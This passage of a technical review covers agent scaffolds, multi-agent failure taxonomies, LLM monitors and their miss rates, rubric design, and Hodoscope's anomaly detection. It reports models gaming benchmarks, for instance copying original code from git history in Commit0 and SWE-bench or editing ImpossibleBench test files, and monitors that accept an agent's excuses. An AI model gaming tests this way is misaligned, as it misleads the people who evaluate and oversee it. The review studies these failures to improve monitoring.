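In November 2026 Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four newer models and a revised scaffold, and ran each combination of model and policy three times. All 16 combinations, including those without a program, averaged at least 98.68. One run with GPT-6.2 Sol reached the full score of 100 for about $31, whereas a full score with Claude Opus 5 had cost $2,986 in July.

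These results fit the view that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Zeng and colleagues found a similar trend on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of 21 games with Schema and 8.7 with a basic scaffold. At maximum effort, the averages were 20.3 and 18.0.

But a score with a ceiling also makes systems look more alike than they are. Lehmann and colleagues still found that automatic repair reduced the number of moves Claude Fable 5.2 made by 12–14% compared with the other policies, though it cost about three times as much. This is apparently because the Claude models hardly ever built a program unless the scaffold required it. In twelve runs where they could call the builder or write a program themselves, they called the builder once. The two GPT-6.2 models built programs without prompting, and for them automatic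 repair had no clear advantage over repair on request. Before making a check compulsory, a designer can look at a few traces to see whether the model already performs it.

Other parts of a scaffold still make a large difference. Lehmann and colleagues cite official results on 55 games that the organisers keep private. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal interface and 99.95% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The second interface improved the model's memory without prescribing how to play. So the evidence that models need less prescribed procedure doesn't show that they need less of every kind of support.

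Results on the public games don't show whether the policies would be equally good on harder or unfamiliar tasks. Lehmann and colleagues developed their scaffold on these games, and all four newer models came out after the games were public, so the models may have seen solutions in training. The games are also deterministic and signal when a level is complete, whereas an agent that misunderstands a customer's request gets no such signal. A scaffold that isn't needed to win these games could therefore still be needed to notice a plausible wrong answer, which the benchmark doesn't test.

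### Roles that leave a check to nobody

The game-playing agents worked alone or with one or two helpers. Other scaffolds imitate an organisation. ChatDev, for example, gives several language models roles from a software company, such as programmer, reviewer and tester.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven scaffolds of this kind on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They used grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the cases they read rather than starting from a list. Human experts read 150 traces in detail. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. A language model then helped apply it to more than 1,600 traces.

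The experts agreed closely on how to apply the categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree on 94%. Besthub.dev's *A Comprehensive Study of Failure Modes in Large‑Language‑Model Based Multi‑Agent Systems*, a digest of an early version, reports a kappa of 0.77 between the language model's labels and the experts', but that test covered only ten dialogues. The annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a later taxonomy with finer distinctions, started at a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Even high agreement doesn't show that a list is complete, because annotators can consistently put a new kind of failure in the same wrong category.

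*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an early count in which 41.8% of failures were classed as system design, 36.9% as misalignment between agents and 21.3% as verification. These shares depend on how each scaffold divides the work. MetaGPT and ChatDev both simulate software companies, but with the same underlying model, MetaGPT had fewer failures of design and coordination and more of verification, according to *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a blog post on the study.

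Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that a verifier role approved after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. The program was unusable because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Verifiers in the study often made only superficial checks like these, such as looking for leftover placeholder comments.

MAST lists "no or incomplete verification" and "incorrect verification" as separate types, and they need different fixes. A stronger model may help if the reviewer tests a program against the rules of chess and gets the rules wrong, but if the reviewer's job ends when the code compiles, a stronger model that sticks to the job will approve the same program. A reviewer who sees only the compiler output can't tell a correct chess program from one that lets a rook move diagonally, because the output is the same for both.

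Dividing the work can also make each agent less likely to look beyond its own part. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability although none of the later ones had checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. It is easy to see how this can happen:

1. A researcher role must deliver a report. It finds almost nothing and delivers a well-written page of background.
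2. An analyst role must turn the report into a probability. Its instructions cover how to weigh evidence, not whether there is any.
3. An editor role must make the answer clear, so it removes the remaining expressions of doubt.

Every agent has done its job, but the final answer is worthless. A single agent doing all three tasks might have remembered how little it found. When the tasks are divided, the analyst learns how little was found only if the report has a place to record it.

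Cemri and colleagues expected that better models would not be enough, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this passage. Their evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the shares of each failure type are probably out of date. They also clarified the role descriptions and rearranged the agents, which improved ChatDev's accuracy by about 14% in the early version but left many failures. The argument about the chess program is more durable, because it depends on what the reviewer is asked to examine and not on how clever the reviewer is.

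### Giving each check an owner

A designer can look for unassigned checks before running anything. The method is to list what the finished work must satisfy, then write down what evidence would settle each point and which role has to obtain it. For the chess program, the list might begin like this:

| Requirement | Evidence that would settle it | Role responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | Compiler output | Reviewer |
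| No part is unfinished | Source code | Reviewer |
| It rejects illegal moves | A run in which someone tries illegal moves | None |
| It recognises checkmate | A run that ends in checkmate | None |
| It offers the kind of opponent the user wanted | The user's original request | None |

The empty cells in the last column are checks that probably won't be done. Filling them may take more than a new instruction, because a role also needs the tools and information to do the check. A reviewer that can read code but not run it can't get the evidence for illegal moves, and one that never sees the user's request can't judge the opponent.

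A named duty can still turn into a formality. The verifiers in *TeamBench*, described earlier, sometimes approved work without inspecting it. The scaffold can make this harder by requiring evidence along with the verdict. In the chess example, it could accept an approval only if it has logged a test involving an illegal move. This would prevent approval without any test, though the test could still be a poor one.

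The list also helps designers decide which roles are unnecessary. A second reviewer that receives the same compiler output as the first has the same blind spot, so it makes the system more expensive to run without covering another row. One agent that can run the program and read the request may cover the whole table.

### A reviewer with no fixed list

Such a table covers only requirements that someone thought of, however carefully the designer fills it in. One remedy is a reviewer who may examine anything in the raw trace and report whatever looks wrong. OPINE-World's periodic review of its own program is a limited version of this. None of the studies above isolates the effect of a separate reviewer with this freedom, but Rodionov tested two simpler ways of inviting an agent to reconsider its approach.

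The first was a response to what Rodionov calls tunnel vision. In one run, the verification agent scored 4.8 on a game where the same version had scored between 48 and 100 in other settings. In another, it used 1,008 actions on a level that people complete in 61. In a new prompt, Rodionov asked agents that kept losing what might be missing from their model of the game, or whether they had overlooked a simple visual clue, and told them to form a new hypothesis. The average score rose from 74.8 to 82.0. The same version also introduced a faster game client, and each version had only one full run, so the prompt may account for only part of the increase.

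The other change was a single instruction to the general agent. Rodionov told it to stop and report any problem, ambiguity or doubt, instead of telling it to continue until it finished. The reports went to a script that only reminded the agent of its goal, suggested that it reread the task description if necessary, and told it to carry on. Average scores still rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent used 2–52% more tokens. They also rose in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of practical command-line tasks, the effects ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

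The benefit of an open invitation therefore varies with the task, while the extra work it adds is fairly constant. A separate reviewer would add more work, because it has to read the trace before commenting. It would also raise false alarms that someone has to investigate, and a clean report would be hard to interpret without a list of what the reviewer examined. Criticism can also remove a correct answer. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents that reviewed one another's forecasts gave up a correct minority view.

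Inviting an agent to report its doubts also does nothing when it has none. The agent in LS20 was sure it could reuse the refuelling stations, so it would have had no reason to stop and report before its energy ran out. A comparison after every move would have caught the mistake at the first step, even if no one suspected the stations.

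## Writing the list of failures a monitor checks for

A monitor can compare each move with a prediction only if the agent has made one. An agent that writes to customers or edits spreadsheets rarely makes predictions exact enough for this, so its monitor usually works from a written list, such as a failure taxonomy for reading traces or a rubric for grading finished work. The list specifies where the monitor should look and lets people count what it finds. Its rules also determine which runs the monitor reads, which errors count, and how the monitor handles a failure that nobody listed.

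### Which failures the rules exclude

AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, has one of the most carefully built taxonomies. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, began with no fixed list. Annotators read traces from a retail assistant, a system for handling cloud outages and a web-browsing system. They described each failure in their own words and merged the descriptions until new traces added nothing. They ended up with nine categories:

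- ignoring an instruction or plan
- inventing, altering or omitting information
- making a malformed tool call
- misreading a tool's output
- misunderstanding the user's goal
- lacking information that the user never gave
- receiving a request that no tool can fulfil
- being blocked by a safety rule or a website
- losing the connection to a tool

The annotators then froze the list and applied it to 45 traces from other sources. This shows that the categories can be used elsewhere, but not that they are complete.

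Other taxonomies serve other purposes. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts 142 failed tasks into six types to help improve the environment around the agent. Most of the types suggest a repair. For example, if agents make mistakes when ranking search results, a tool can do the ranking. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses its taxonomy to compare models across seven benchmarks. Its six types are unreadable output, invalid tool calls, faulty reasoning, and running out of steps, context or time.

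| Taxonomy | Runs covered | Error labelled | Labels per run | Place for an unlisted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx (Barke and colleagues) | Failed | The first one the agent never recovers from | One | "Inconclusive", with a custom label |
| Aegis (Song and colleagues) | Failed | The first failed part of the task | One | None |
| UniACE (Zhu and colleagues) | Scored as failed by the benchmark | Any that contributed | One or more | None |

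All three start from runs already judged to be failures. Suppose an agent opens a private file it has no reason to read and then answers the question correctly. If the benchmark grades only the answer, UniACE's classifier never receives the trace. It wouldn't receive AERA's crashes either, because AERA's evaluator recorded them as solved games. Zhu and colleagues do keep the full execution records, so someone could later check the successful runs for other problems.

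Aegis also ignores errors that the agent corrects and that don't affect the outcome, such as a mistyped command. That makes sense for finding out why tasks fail, but a monitor meant to detect risky behavior needs a different rule, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder and restores it from a backup may not have a backup next time.

The choice of which error to label can change the diagnosis of a run. In one trace, a browsing agent failed to download a PDF, and an earlier dataset recorded this as the cause of failure. Barke and colleagues noticed that the system recovered by handing the job to a file-handling agent. That agent saved the file, then tried to read it from a location that didn't exist. Under AgentRx's rule, this second error, which came 30 steps after the first, is the cause.

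Lists of failures that share a name can still have different categories. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) describes its nine categories as AgentRx's labels with small changes of wording. But its list includes looping, trusting malicious content and contaminated memory, none of which has its own category in AgentRx. AgentAtlas also has no category for lost connections, blocked access, unsupported requests or missing information from the user. Anyone comparing failure counts from the two should therefore check the definitions first.

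### One label, default answers and "other"

Zhu and colleagues describe a run that shows how a label can lead developers to the wrong repair. The agent had to name the headmaster of the school that the president of the Philippines attended. It identified the school, but the school's website refused its requests with a 403 error, and it kept searching until it ran out of steps. With saved copies of the pages, the same agent answered correctly. The natural label on UniACE's list is "iteration limit exceeded", which might lead a developer to give the agent more steps. AgentRx's checklist mentions 403 errors under blocked access, so a developer using it might fix the access instead.

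Allowing only one label per run hides all but one cause. In 44 runs of the web-browsing system, AgentRx's annotators marked 295 failures. The dataset keeps them all, but a summary with one root cause per run leaves out 251 of them. In one run, the agent made plans around a PDF that it wrongly believed it had downloaded, and a safety filter blocked it much later. The annotators chose the invented download as the cause, while AgentRx's automated judge chose the filter. Allowing two labels would have let the record include both.

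When a run can have several failure labels, a label's share of all labels can differ from the share of runs that have it. If ten runs fail with unreadable output and five of them also time out, unreadable output makes up 67% of the labels, although it occurred in every run. UniACE reports shares of labels, so its percentages don't show how many runs had each problem.

A judge may also fail to use a category on its list and instead use a broad one for anything it can't place. When Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the taxonomy and its yes/no questions, it treated "ignoring an instruction or plan" as a catch-all for the retail traces. It correctly labelled 6% of the cases in which the agent had misunderstood the user's goal, and 61% when it also received a log of specific rules that the run had broken, though only six traces involved this error. Missing information from the user was the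 most common cause in the retail traces, at 13 of 39, and the judge never identified it correctly with or without the log.

The log helped because it turned general categories into checks on particular facts. In one run, an assistant told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a check that recounted the options in the tool's response, and the count didn't match. With such evidence, the judge found the decisive step in 43% of retail runs, up from 30%. The improvement was much smaller for the cloud-outage system, where the judge already found 80% of the steps without it.

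A checklist whose default answer is "no" can also hide uncertainty. The diagnostic tool in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate true-or-false check for each of ten failure types. In one check, the judge decides whether an action matched the purpose of the previous step, and picks from four kinds of mismatch or "none". The prompt has no option for unclear cases, so "false" can mean that the judge found the action acceptable or that it couldn't tell.

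A live monitor built this way flags a run only if at least one of its ten checks is positive. A run with a kind of failure that isn't on the list gets ten negative results, the same as a run with no failure.

An "other" option lets a monitor record failures that its list doesn't cover. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that searched for the richest person in China and found an outdated snippet naming the wrong billionaire. The agent read the snippet correctly, invented nothing and used a working tool, so none of AgentRx's nine categories fits well. AgentRx has a tenth option, which requires the judge to describe the failure in its own words. But that option is labelled "use sparingly", and models given an escape value in a form often ignored it even without such a warning. The label may keep judges from using "other" for ordinary failures, but it may also lead them to put some new failures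 into old categories.

A monitor's record can avoid most of these problems if it separates the questions:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Outcome of the run | Succeeded, failed, unclear |
| Each listed failure | Present, absent, can't tell, with step numbers |
| Recovery from each failure found | Yes, no, can't tell |
| Main cause, if the run failed | One of the failures found, or unclear |
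| Anything else wrong | Free text, or "nothing found" |

### What a miss rate can show

A designer who has written a list will want to know how many failures the monitor misses. AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), measures this for language models acting as monitors. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one case of misbehaviour and one benign response to the same task. Two rates summarise the results:

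miss rate = misbehaviour the monitor passed / all misbehaviour

false alarm rate = benign responses the monitor flagged / all benign responses

A monitor can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything, so neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. Across the 22 models tested, monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms.

The monitors had to look for any kind of misbehaviour, but the test cases came from three listed categories: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and exploiting loopholes in a task. The researchers kept only clear cases. For sycophancy, a model had to answer correctly without a misleading hint and switch to the hinted answer with one. For loopholes, two experts had to agree that the response was strategic. These rules make the labels trustworthy, but they remove the ambiguous cases that a live monitor also has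 to judge.

The miss rate can therefore show which of two monitors is better at catching clear cases of these kinds, or that a monitor is too weak to use. It can't show how much the monitor will miss in practice. If s is the share of real failures that resemble the test cases, L is the miss rate on those and U is the miss rate on all others, then:

overall miss rate = s × L + (1 − s) × U

With L at 10%, s at 80% and U at 90%, the monitor misses 26% of failures. The benchmark measures only L.

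Some evidence suggests that how well a monitor catches listed failures is a poor guide to how well it catches unlisted ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on about 154,000 examples of known misbehaviour. It improved mostly on similar misbehaviour, and the gains did not reliably carry over to new kinds. A larger model might generalise better.

The same limit applies when designers plant failures to test a monitor. Bi and colleagues created one of their two test sets by inserting failures from their own ten-type taxonomy into successful runs. This is a good way to check that a tool finds what it was built to find, but it can't reveal a type of failure missing from the taxonomy. Their other test set came from independent researchers, who marked where each run went wrong but not the type of failure, so it can't test the categories either.

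### When a weighted score misses quality

Rubrics can describe success as well as failure. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic judgment gives one overall score, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes/no questions. Many systems then add up the scores, giving more weight to important criteria.

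*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any finite set of criteria, there is a possible true measure of quality that is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them. For that measure, the best weighted sum does no better than giving every output the same score.

Suppose an agent handles refund requests that it may grant or refuse, as long as it tells the customer truthfully which it did. The rubric has two criteria: the message announces a refund, and the account shows one.

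| What the agent did | Message announces refund | Account shows refund | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid and said so | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Announced a refund but didn't pay | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Paid without saying so | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Did neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an output's score is a constant d, plus a if it meets the first criterion and b if it meets the second. The two good outputs score a + b + d and d, and the two bad ones score a + d and b + d. Both pairs average (a + b)/2 + d, so no choice of weights can make the good outputs score higher on average than the bad ones.

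In general, a designer with n criteria and a constant can adjust only n + 1 numbers. Those numbers cannot represent every pattern of quality across more than n + 1 different outputs. The refund example has four outputs and three adjustable numbers, so they miss exactly one pattern, apart from its scale and sign.

The theorem covers only weighted sums. If c₁ and c₂ are the two criteria, this formula recovers the true quality in all four cases:

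quality = 1 − 2c₁ − 2c₂ + 4c₁c₂

The output is good when the two answers match. A designer could get the same result by adding one criterion, "the message agrees with the account". Each of the four outputs has a different set of scores, so the scores contain the necessary information and only the way of combining them is wrong. The rubric would need a new criterion only if a good output and a bad one had the same score on every criterion.

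The theorem also shows only that such a measure of quality exists, not that real quality is likely to behave this way. Designers choose criteria they expect to track quality, and the criteria often do. Chen and colleagues cite the work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex measures of quality, a stronger claim than the theorem proves. Gupta and colleagues say their theorems offer insight into possible failures and do not refute the practical performance of fixed criteria.

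Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue for generating new criteria for each request. But each new list is also finite, so the theorem still applies to the possible answers to that request. The practical argument for tailored criteria is stronger. A rubric for factual answers may be useless for a story, and their method beat the best earlier result on a standard test of judges by 2.1%.

### Finding gaps by comparing attempts

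A missing criterion is hard to notice by reading a rubric, so *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, tests each rubric on several attempts at the same task. In its example, a user asks an agent to add a Total column to a sheet called Q3 and leave the other sheets unchanged.

| Criterion | Live formulas | Pasted numbers | Live formulas, and a restyled header elsewhere |
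|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 has a Total column | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Each total is correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No other sheet is modified | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |

The first two attempts get the same score, but only the first will update its totals when someone changes a monthly figure. The user probably cares about that, but no criterion covers it. The third attempt shows that "modified" is unclear, because a judge may or may not count a change of style as a modification.

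Hasanbeig and colleagues define four defects, each with a sign that appears when a judge grades several attempts:

- **Unfair:** attempts that do what the user wanted fail the criterion.
- **Incomplete:** attempts differ in some important way that no criterion scores.
- **Non-discriminating:** every attempt gets the same verdict.
- **Uncheckable:** the judge can't support its verdict with evidence, so the verdict may change when the judge repeats the grading.

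The third sign is only a warning, because all attempts may pass a safety requirement when they are all safe. Deleting the requirement would then leave the next unsafe attempt unpenalized.

RubricCraft divides the work among four roles. A solver produces attempts, a grader gives each verdict with its evidence, an analyser looks for defects and for differences that no criterion scores, and a fixer edits the rubric. The grader then applies the new version. If it grades the same attempts again, any systematic change in scores comes from the rubric.

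The main experiment used three models' outputs on 259 spreadsheet tasks. Hasanbeig and colleagues called an output wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it had to change matched a reference workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs, while rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook passed 42.6%. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, while the simpler rubrics failed 2.6%.

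Repair did not cause this improvement. The rubrics in the main experiment came from a process that saw only one attempt per task, and the generator that wrote the first drafts had an advantage: it could see how the reference workbook differed from the original. A second test graded GPT-6 Astra's outputs with each version of the rubric:

| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Written from the task and original workbook | 47.3% |
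| RubricCraft's first draft | 32.7% |
| Repaired using one attempt | 32.1% |
| Repaired using attempts from three models | 40.6% |

Repair with a single attempt changed almost nothing, as expected for a method based on differences. Repair with three models passed more outputs marked wrong than the first draft did, but some of those outputs were probably right, because the references contained errors.

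Reviewer agents audited 19 of the 20 rubrics that only the three-model process had changed. They judged 11 of the changes improvements, four harmful and four neutral, and found errors in the reference workbooks for 11 of the tasks. So a reference is worth checking when several models disagree with it. But the auditors were also models, and the process had tuned its repairs on the same outputs that the experiment then graded. The audit is therefore better evidence that comparing attempts can uncover real defects than that comparing them improves grading overall.

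One of the harmful kinds of repair made a rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts can't reveal a mistake they all share. If all three models had pasted numbers in the Total column, comparing their attempts would not have shown that the rubric should require formulas. Comparison can even make the rubric worse, because a criterion that every attempt fails looks unfair, and the fixer may relax it.

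A judge also needs adequate evidence to apply a good criterion. The agents had saved their workbooks without computed values, so the judge at first had to work out the formulas itself. In one bond model, the agent treated an entire final payment of $15,900 as interest, which produced a gain of $15,825 where the reference had $825, and the judge gave it full marks. After Excel recalculated the workbook, the same judge noticed the error using the same rubric. Across all tasks, recalculation reduced by about a third the number of wrong outputs that passed under RubricCraft's rubrics.

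### Criticism from a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric

Rubricon, by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), looks for missing criteria without relying on differences between attempts. A model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric. A separate reviewer sees only the task and this answer, and lists what a good answer would still need. Another model call turns the relevant items into new criteria, unless the rubric already covers them.

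In the spreadsheet example, a model could satisfy all three criteria by pasting numbers instead of formulas. A reviewer that knew the rubric might check only that the column exists and the totals are correct, while one that knew only the request might object that the totals won't update. The second reviewer could notice this even if every earlier attempt had pasted numbers, provided it knows why formulas matter, but it won't help if it has the same gap in its knowledge as the other models.

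In a second procedure, a model writes answers that are deliberately bad in ways the rubric may miss, and a reviewer without access to the rubric identifies the defects. Rubricon then removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy, or that weaker models pass clearly more often than stronger ones.

On benchmarks with rubrics written by experts, Rubricon's rankings of answers agreed with the experts' rankings 9% more closely than those of the best alternative method. This supports the method as a whole, but expert rubrics can also have gaps, and a method doesn't score higher on this measure for finding them.

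Tkachenko and colleagues also advise leaving out basic criteria that any current model would pass. This suits a benchmark for ranking models, but a monitor has to catch rare failures. "The agent did not pay the refund twice" may be true of 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and still be the most important item on the list.

Their advice on wording is more widely useful. Each criterion should test one thing, state what counts as a pass, and make sense without the other criteria. But if quality depends on whether two facts agree, as in the refund example, the agreement itself should be a criterion.

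### Rubrics and holistic judgments

A holistic judge reads the whole output and gives one verdict without a list of criteria. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite earlier findings that such judges favour longer answers, are influenced by the order of the answers, and give unstable verdicts. Explicit criteria should reduce these problems because every judge answers the same questions, but they don't remove them. When one judge graded the same spreadsheets three times, its pass or fail verdict changed for 6–10% of outputs, whichever rubric it used. The experiment didn't include a holistic judge, so it doesn't show how much more consistent a rubric is.

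Rubrics have a clearer advantage when someone questions a verdict. In one task, an agent had to replace fixed numbers in a financial model with formulas where appropriate. It replaced the value 0.053 with a link to a cell containing the same value. The benchmark's checker failed the task because it required this cell and others to stay the same, and they had changed. RubricCraft's rubric gave full marks, and a reader can trace that verdict to a criterion that accepts equivalent live links. Someone who disagrees can change the criterion and grade the work again. A holistic judge can also explain its verdict, but its explanation won't list everything it failed to consider.

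Coverage is harder to compare. A holistic judge is free to report any problem in the evidence, including one no one anticipated, while a solution copied from git history would satisfy a rubric that only requires the tests to pass. But the judge may still miss problems it is free to report. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight models to diagnose short traces, with and without a menu of failure types. Without the menu, the models' agreement with the intended labels fell by 15 to 40 percentage points. The menu may have helped the models recognise failures, or it may only have given them the expected wording. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because a model had written the traces and labels, and no one had validated the method for matching free-text answers to labels.

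A longer list doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In the spreadsheet experiment, the simpler rubrics were almost five times as long as RubricCraft's and covered more of the required fixes (57% against 46%). But they passed more wrong outputs, and 14.0% of their criteria contradicted the benchmark's requirements, compared with 2.6% for RubricCraft.

The two approaches work best as separate steps in a monitor. The monitor can use a rubric to check known requirements in every run, and a holistic reviewer can look for anything else in a sample of runs. The reviewer should probably work without seeing the rubric or its results, as in Rubricon, although none of these studies tests that arrangement in a live monitor.

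### Drafting the list

For an agent that handles refunds, a designer could proceed as follows.

1. **Decide what each failure type is for.** Write down who will act on it and how. Song and colleagues split "change the reservation" into judging whether the rules allow the change and carrying it out, because errors in the two need different repairs.
2. **Read raw traces before choosing categories.** Include runs scored as successes and every kind of task the agent does. In AgentRx's data, missing information from the user caused a third of the retail failures and none of the web-browsing ones. Blocked access caused a fifth of the web-browsing failures and none of the retail ones.
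3. **Turn each type into a question about evidence.** "Did the agent behave carelessly?" is hard to check. "Does the payment log show two refunds for one order?" has an answer, and the monitor can quote the relevant lines.
4. **Keep critical failures out of the average.** A double refund should fail the run however many points the agent earns for politeness. Add a criterion for each pair of facts that must agree, such as the message and the account.
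5. **Grade varied attempts.** Use several model families and include some poor work. For every pair with the same score, ask whether a customer or an accountant would prefer one of them, and add a criterion if the reason is general.
6. **Try to satisfy the list with a bad result.** Have one model write a reply that meets every criterion, and have a reviewer who hasn't seen the list criticise it. A person should decide which complaints become criteria, particularly when all the models agree that a requirement is unfair.
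7. **Plant each rare failure at least once.** A check that has never found anything may be working perfectly or may be broken.
8. **Test on failures that someone else collected.** That person should not have seen the list. Report the miss rate for each listed type separately from the miss rate for everything else, and read all the entries under "anything else wrong" before freezing the first version.

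## Looking for failures that are on no list

Tests with planted or collected failures cover only the kinds of failure that people have thought of or come across. Anomaly detection can find other kinds because it flags events that differ from a reference set, so the designer doesn't have to specify in advance what a failure looks like. The designer still has to decide how to describe the events and what to compare them with, and either decision can hide an error.

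### Features, a reference set, a score and a person

Suppose an agent handles refunds, and its designer has just switched to a new model. Anomaly detection would involve four steps:

1. **Choose the features.** The designer describes each run in terms that a program can compare, such as how often the agent called each tool.
2. **Choose the reference set.** Last month's runs with the old model are an obvious choice.
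3. **Score the difference.** A program ranks the new runs by how much they differ from the old ones.
4. **Have a person judge the result.** Someone reads the highest-ranked runs and decides whether anything is wrong.

If the old model looked up one order per refund and the new one sometimes looks up 40, the runs with 40 lookups will rank at the top, even though nobody put "reads other customers' orders" on a list. A person still has to find out whether the lookups are a privacy violation, a harmless retry loop or a customer with 40 orders.

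Asking a capable model to report anything suspicious is simpler, but it can miss failures that nobody has described to the model. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tested this on a run from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which the agent had used the command "git log" to find the official fix in the project's history. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the command as non-suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". The same model flagged it at once when asked again with a description of the trick.

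This is a single example, and programmers often read a project's history for good reasons. The test also doesn't show whether the warned judge would have flagged innocent uses too. But other evidence suggests that model judges excuse too much. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found that models often cleared a dishonest coding run because the user in it had accepted the agent's work. The Hodoscope team's release post, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), reports that monitors frequently accepted an agent's own justification for cheating. The team therefore leaves the final judgment to a person and uses software only to choose what that person reads first.

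### How Hodoscope compares groups of runs

Hodoscope is a tool for finding behaviour that is more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups might be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on different sets of tasks. The idea is that misbehaviour tends to be uneven, since one model may find a loophole that others miss. The tool works in four steps:

1. **Summarize.** A language model rewrites each tool call and its result as two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file" and "For inspecting surrounding logic".
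2. **Embed.** A second model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, chosen so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A program then flattens these onto a two-dimensional map.
3. **Estimate densities.** For each group, the program smooths the points into an estimate of how common its actions are at every place on the map.
4. **Subtract.** The program takes a group's density and subtracts the average density of the other groups.

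With K groups, the difference for group g at a point p is:

Δ(p) = density of g at p − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

In this invented example with three models, the subtraction removes an action that every model performs and leaves one that is typical of model A:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
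| Read the git history | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Hodoscope colours the map red where the chosen group is over-represented and blue where it is under-represented. A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas to read the original actions. The tool can also produce a ranked list, which starts with the action that has the largest difference. It then favours actions that have a large difference and are far from those already listed, so that the list doesn't fill up with near copies.

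Summarizing is the main expense, because it takes one model call per action. Zhong and colleagues processed 11,855 actions for about $35.

### The shortcut in Commit0

In the Commit0 benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a real software project after most of its code has been removed. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and saw a cluster of git commands in MiniMax-M2.5's runs. The benchmark had left the project's full git history in place, so the agent could look up the original code and copy it.

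*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the repair from the perspective of OpenHands, which runs the evaluations. Its developers switched to copies of the projects without the history and ran the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Run time before | Run time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
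| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is strong, because reviewers saw the copying in its traces, its score fell by more than half and its runs took nearly four times as long without the shortcut. The other four drops are harder to interpret. Every score in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and each of the others lost two, and a drop of two tasks could partly be chance. The table may also leave out some models that copied, since the release post names Claude Opus as also using the history.

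Commit0's score did not reveal the problem, because copied code passes the same tests as original code. The traces recorded the copying, but nobody had thought to search them for git commands.

### How soon a reviewer reaches the first real case

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer following Hodoscope's order would have to read before reaching clear misbehaviour. Besides Commit0, they used two sets of runs with known problems. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass the coding tasks only by cheating, and the researchers looked for edits to the test files. In the SWE-bench set, a model called iQuest-Coder-V1 had read official fixes in the git history.

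They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the average position of the first clear case over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the data.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison with other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No densities, only distance on the map | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
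| Older, weaker models for summaries and embedding | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cluster-based outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

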